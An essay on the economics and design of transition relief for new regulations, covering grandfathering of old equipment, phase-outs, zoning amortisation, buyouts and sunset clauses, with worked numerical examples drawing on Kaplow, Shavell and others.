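A government that restricts a whole industry has to decide how much time, if any, to give firms that invested under the old rules. A grace period affects what owners do once the rule is in place. If investors expect one, that also affects what they build years earlier.

### How expected relief changes investment

Kaplow (1986), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions*, compared legal change to other business risks. A company can lose its investment because customers change their minds or a rival builds something better, and governments usually leave the company to insure itself or spread the risk among shareholders. Treating losses from new laws the same way seemed more efficient to Kaplow.

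*Transition Policy* (Kaplow 2003) uses floods to show how government relief can lead people to invest too much. If the government pays for flood damage, people build too much on land that floods, because they keep the profit in dry years and taxpayers cover the loss in wet ones. Relief for makers of a hazardous product has the same effect. Suppose a factory costs 100 to build. It will be worth 150 if its product proves safe and nothing if the government bans the product, and investors put the chance of a ban at 40%. Without relief, the factory is worth 90 on average, so nobody builds it. If investors expect the government to refund the 100 after a ban, the factory is worth 130 to them on average, so they build it.

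The argument against relief works only if investors can see that a rule might come. As Kaplow acknowledges, it also depends on the rule being a good one, since relief is useful when it weakens a mistaken rule.

Shavell (2024), in *Risk Aversion and the Desirability of Attenuated Legal Change*, argues that insurance against legal change is largely unavailable to owners because a new rule can hit every firm in an industry at once, whereas a house fire usually leads to one claim. He therefore recommends that governments generally make new standards somewhat less strict than they otherwise would. Kaplow had already pointed out that large companies with many shareholders hardly need such insurance. Softening a rule to protect people from risk therefore makes more sense for a fisherman who has borrowed to buy quota than for a large company like DuPont.

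### When sparing old equipment is efficient

Once a factory exists, making its owner replace working equipment may cost more than it achieves. Shavell (2008), in *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering*, works out when this is so. An old safety device already prevents some harm, so a new one is worth only the additional harm it prevents. Keeping the old device is efficient if

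$$p_1h + m \le x + p_2h - s + t$$

Here $h$ is the harm an accident would cause, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the chances of an accident with the old and new devices. The old device costs $m$ to maintain and would sell for $s$. The new one costs $x$, and $t$ is any other cost of switching, such as closing the factory during installation. In Shavell's examples, $p_1$ is 7%.

| Situation | Net cost of switching | Expected harm avoided | Efficient choice |
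|---|---|---|---|
| Harm of $700,000; new device cuts the chance to 5% | $20,000 | $14,000 | Keep |
| Same, but the old device needs $9,000 of upkeep | $11,000 | $14,000 | Replace |
| Harm of $900,000; new device cuts the chance to 4% | $22,000 | $27,000 | Replace |
| Same, with $8,000 in other switching costs | $30,000 | $27,000 | Keep |
| Same, but a renovation lowers those costs to $1,000 | $23,000 | $27,000 | Replace |

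Even where a gradual phase-out is otherwise better, a renovation can make immediate replacement the better choice, because the factory has already stopped work and hired engineers. This is one reason to end an exemption when the owner rebuilds.

The argument covers only durable investments. A firm can at any time change how often it inspects a tank for leaks, so Shavell sees no reason to exempt existing firms from a new inspection schedule. By the same logic, the EU could have given vendors more time to redesign existing hiring tools while requiring documentation immediately.

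The efficient choice can also change as equipment becomes more expensive to maintain and better replacements appear. Shavell therefore criticises the open-ended exemption for American coal plants, and would have limited its duration or required evidence for continuing it. He is more accepting of an exemption for a house that stands 30 feet from the road when a new rule requires 50. Moving the house would cost at least tens of thousands of dollars for a mostly aesthetic benefit, and neither the cost nor the benefit is likely to change much over time.

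Nash and Revesz (2007), in *Grandfathering and Environmental Regulation*, also object to exemptions without significant limits, arguing that they create bad incentives and that fairness does not justify them. The Bush administration had defended its wider exemption for old plants as a way to encourage modernisation. Nash and Revesz accept that it encouraged some desirable projects but argue that it discouraged others.

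Shavell and Kaplow disagree less than they seem to. Shavell agrees that relief is harmful where polluters pay for all the damage they cause, because each owner then has an incentive to replace old equipment at the right time. Under a fixed standard, the regulator has to decide when replacement is worthwhile. Shavell argues that an exemption does not weaken the rule if the regulator grants it only where replacement would be wasteful. But regulators get much of their information about costs from incumbents, as the EPA did from OxyChem, and Shavell acknowledges that incumbents' self-interest may have produced too much grandfathering.

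### What owners can fairly expect

Defenders of relief often appeal to owners' reliance on existing rules as well as to efficiency. Hsu (2006) reports that the case for exempting old coal plants in 1977 was that democratic governments do not change the rules in the middle of the game and that doing so would discourage investment. Potts reports a related argument in *Trading Grandfathered Air*, that owners cannot be expected to foresee changes in science or social norms.

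Kaplow calls the reliance argument circular. Owners can reasonably expect relief only if governments normally grant it, so their expectations cannot justify granting it. This objection is weaker where the government made a specific promise, as Germany did when it extended the lives of its reactors in 2010. On investment, Shavell argues that firms that meet a pollution standard do not pay for the pollution that remains, so they tend to do too much of the regulated activity already. If fear of stricter rules leads them to do less, that is usually an improvement.

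The people who breathe the pollution have expectations too. A permit to run a factory does not obviously include a right to keep injuring the neighbours once the harm is known. Potts cites a congressional report's estimate that pollution from American power plants killed about 30,000 people a year. Ignorance may excuse the harm an owner caused before anyone knew of the danger, but it does not entitle him to keep causing it. If he deserves something for his loss, the state can compensate him instead of letting him continue.

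An immediate ban can also injure people. Towns need chlorine to treat drinking water, and when coal plants replaced nuclear reactors in Germany, their pollution killed people. Paying the owners would not have prevented these harms. Keeping a service running is therefore a better reason for delay than the owners' losses, and it justifies only as much delay as the customers need.

Relief can also win consent. Harvey (2016) quotes Revesz as saying that exempting existing polluters can win their support "or at least to blunt the opposition". Kaplow replies that governments can use compensation to overcome opposition to bad rules as easily as to good ones, and that they may compensate only the losers with political influence. Interest groups that expect compensation for losing a privilege also have more reason to lobby for the privilege in the first place. Huber adds that lawmakers may put off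 necessary reforms if custom obliges them to grant relief each time.

### An invented comparison

Suppose an immediate ban on a hazardous technology would cost $9 billion in abandoned equipment and interrupted service. A four-year phase-out would give firms time to switch and reduce that cost to $3 billion, but the technology would continue to cause harm in the meantime. If that harm fell evenly from $2 billion a year to zero, it would average $1 billion a year and total $4 billion. The phase-out would then cost $7 billion in all, making it the better choice.

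Now suppose there is a 50% chance that incumbents get the exemption renewed for ten years, with harm of $1 billion a year. This adds $5 billion on average and raises the expected cost of the phase-out to $12 billion, so the ban is better. The phase-out is cheaper only if the chance of renewal is below 20%.

The phase-out could still be worth $12 billion if the ban might not pass. With no restriction, harm of $2 billion a year would total $28 billion over the same fourteen years. If the phase-out is certain to pass and a failed ban would leave the technology unrestricted throughout, the ban is the better choice only when its chance of passing is above 84%.

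Some technologies also carry a small chance of an irreversible loss. The next table values such a loss at $500 billion and assumes that its yearly chance stays constant until the phase-out ends, because even one remaining user could cause it. Each extra year of notice saves firms less than the one before. The table leaves out the chance of renewal, and all amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Length of phase-out | Cost to firms and customers | Ordinary harm | Total | Total with a 0.1% yearly chance of irreversible loss | Total with a 0.3% chance |
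|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (immediate ban) | 9.0 | 0 | 9.0 | 9.0 | **9.0** |
| 1 year | 7.0 | 1 | 8.0 | 8.5 | 9.5 |
| 2 years | 5.4 | 2 | 7.4 | **8.4** | 10.4 |
| 3 years | 4.1 | 3 | 7.1 | 8.6 | 11.6 |
| 4 years | 3.0 | 4 | **7.0** | 9.0 | 13.0 |

Another year of delay is worthwhile if

$$C(T) - C(T+1) > 1 + pL$$

where $C(T)$ is the cost to firms and customers of a phase-out lasting $T$ years, 1 is the ordinary harm that another year adds, $p$ is the yearly chance of irreversible loss and $L$ is its size. A chance of one in a thousand halves the best schedule from four years to two. At three in a thousand, no delay is justified.

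The risk of irreversible harm also makes renewal more expensive. If that risk is 0.1% a year, ten more years would cost $15 billion instead of $10 billion. The two-year phase-out is then better than the ban only if the chance of renewal is below 4%.

Nobody can distinguish a 0.1% yearly chance of irreversible loss from a 0.3% chance by observing a technology for a few years, yet the two risks call for different policies. Officials who don't know which risk they face should lean towards a shorter phase-out, because they can extend the schedule later but cannot undo the loss. This does not apply when the substitute carries a comparable risk.

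### Billboards and other non-conforming uses

American zoning law provides a precedent for exempting existing uses from new restrictions. When a town rezones a district for housing, the district may already contain a shop or billboard that the new rules forbid, which lawyers call a non-conforming use. The US Constitution requires governments to pay for property they take, so towns could not simply close these uses without compensation, as Varadarajan (2003) explains in *Billboards and Big Utilities*. Towns let them continue if the owners made no major alterations, and expected them to disappear gradually. But the zoning restrictions gave existing owners an economic advantage and a reason to stay, much as the Clean Air Act did for owners of old coal plants.

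Some towns used amortisation, which gives the owner a fixed period to recover the investment and then ends the use without compensation. If a billboard's owner still has $40,000 to recover and earns $8,000 a year from it, a five-year period would cover the investment.

Courts generally accept amortisation if the period is reasonable. According to Varadarajan, they weigh the public benefit against the owner's loss, compare the length of the period with the investment, or do both. Some judges also count the owner's temporary monopoly as compensation. If a ban on new billboards lets the owner of an existing one charge an extra $2,000 a year, he gains $10,000 over a five-year amortisation period. The extra income also gives him a reason to seek an extension.

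Varadarajan reports that amortisation has eliminated many non-conforming uses, although state courts differ in how far they tolerate it. In 1954 a California court let Los Angeles give a plumbing business five years to leave a residential district. Pennsylvania's highest court rejected the method altogether in 1991, after a town had given an adult bookshop ninety days. Legislatures can also rule it out, as Congress did for lawful billboards along major federal highways in 1978 by requiring cash compensation for their removal.

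Varadarajan proposed amortisation for old coal plants. A 1998 Senate bill would have given them ten years to meet the standards for new plants, but it failed.

When the length of an exemption for a hazardous technology depends largely on how much of the investment the owner has left to recover, the newest plant may get the most time, however dangerous it is. An owner who hurried to build before the rule could do better than one who held back. Lawmakers could correct this by allowing less time where the harm is greater, and by setting a cutoff date in the past and ignoring money spent after it.

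### Designing relief that ends

If an exemption expires on a set date and the ban then applies by default, incumbents must win a vote to keep the exemption, whereas an open-ended exemption lasts until opponents win a vote to end it. A later legislature can still change the date with a single line, perhaps in a large bill that must pass for other reasons. Requiring a separate vote on each renewal would make such changes more visible, but a majority able to change the date could also repeal that requirement.

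**Falling allowances** limit the damage if incumbents win more time. In the four-year phase-out above, harm falls to $0.5 billion a year by the end of the third year, so freezing the schedule then would preserve a quarter of the original harm. Large early cuts are especially valuable. Kaplow observes that imposing 90% of a reform at once often gives up much less than a tenth of its net benefit, because the last part of the reform usually achieves the least for its cost. The American lead rule of 1985 made most of the cut early and left the ban for later. A legislature can still freeze a falling schedule or stretch out the remaining steps, as the European Commission has proposed for free carbon permits.

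A rising fee on an exemption makes renewal less valuable to the holder. If an exemption earns firms $100 million a year and the fee takes $80 million, a ten-year extension is worth $200 million to them instead of $1 billion, so they have less reason to spend money on getting one. But a later legislature can cut the rate or excuse favoured users, and it may let the activity continue because it has come to depend on the revenue.

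**A buyout** pays the incumbent to stop. Kaplow ranks compensation above other relief of equal value because it ends the hazardous activity immediately. An exemption lets existing producers continue, and a delay may also let new ones start. But owners who can refuse a buyout may hold out for a high price, as New Zealand's fishermen did, and future investors may expect compensation too. Paying only for unrecovered investment made before a past date would reduce both problems. A later legislature can allow the activity again, though someone would have to pay to rebuild any dismantled plant.

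A cut-off date set in the past prevents a rush to qualify and limits the number of firms that will later lobby for renewal. Varadarajan notes that under the Clean Air Act, a plant counted as new if construction began after the EPA proposed a standard for it, even if the standard was not yet final. A legislature can undo both effects by postponing the date, as the EU did for AI systems, because firms that entered the market between the old and new dates then become exempt.

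Non-transferable permissions end with their original holder, which avoids the transitional gains trap found in fisheries. However, they cannot move to firms that need them more. Trading of that kind reduced the cost of removing lead from gasoline. An owner may be able to sell the whole company with its permission unless the law treats that as a transfer. If a later legislature allows sales, the current holders receive a windfall and the buyers become a new group with money to lose.

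Independent review requires the holder of an exemption to show regularly that no substitute is available. Members of the Montreal Protocol reviewed American exemptions for methyl bromide this way, and the exemptions shrank almost to nothing. Reviewers need sources of information other than the holder. A legislature can weaken them by cutting their budget or changing who appoints them, or bypass them by granting an exemption itself.

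An ordinary law cannot stop a later legislature from changing these rules, but it can make them harder to change. Kaplow warns that this lets a government prolong its policies after voters have rejected them, so it can protect bad rules as well as good ones. Investment in substitutes is probably the most useful protection for a deadline that deserves to last. Such investment gave some large refiners a reason to defend the American lead limits. A government can create similar support by getting substitutes built before the sunset date, so that their owners would lose money if the deadline were extended.
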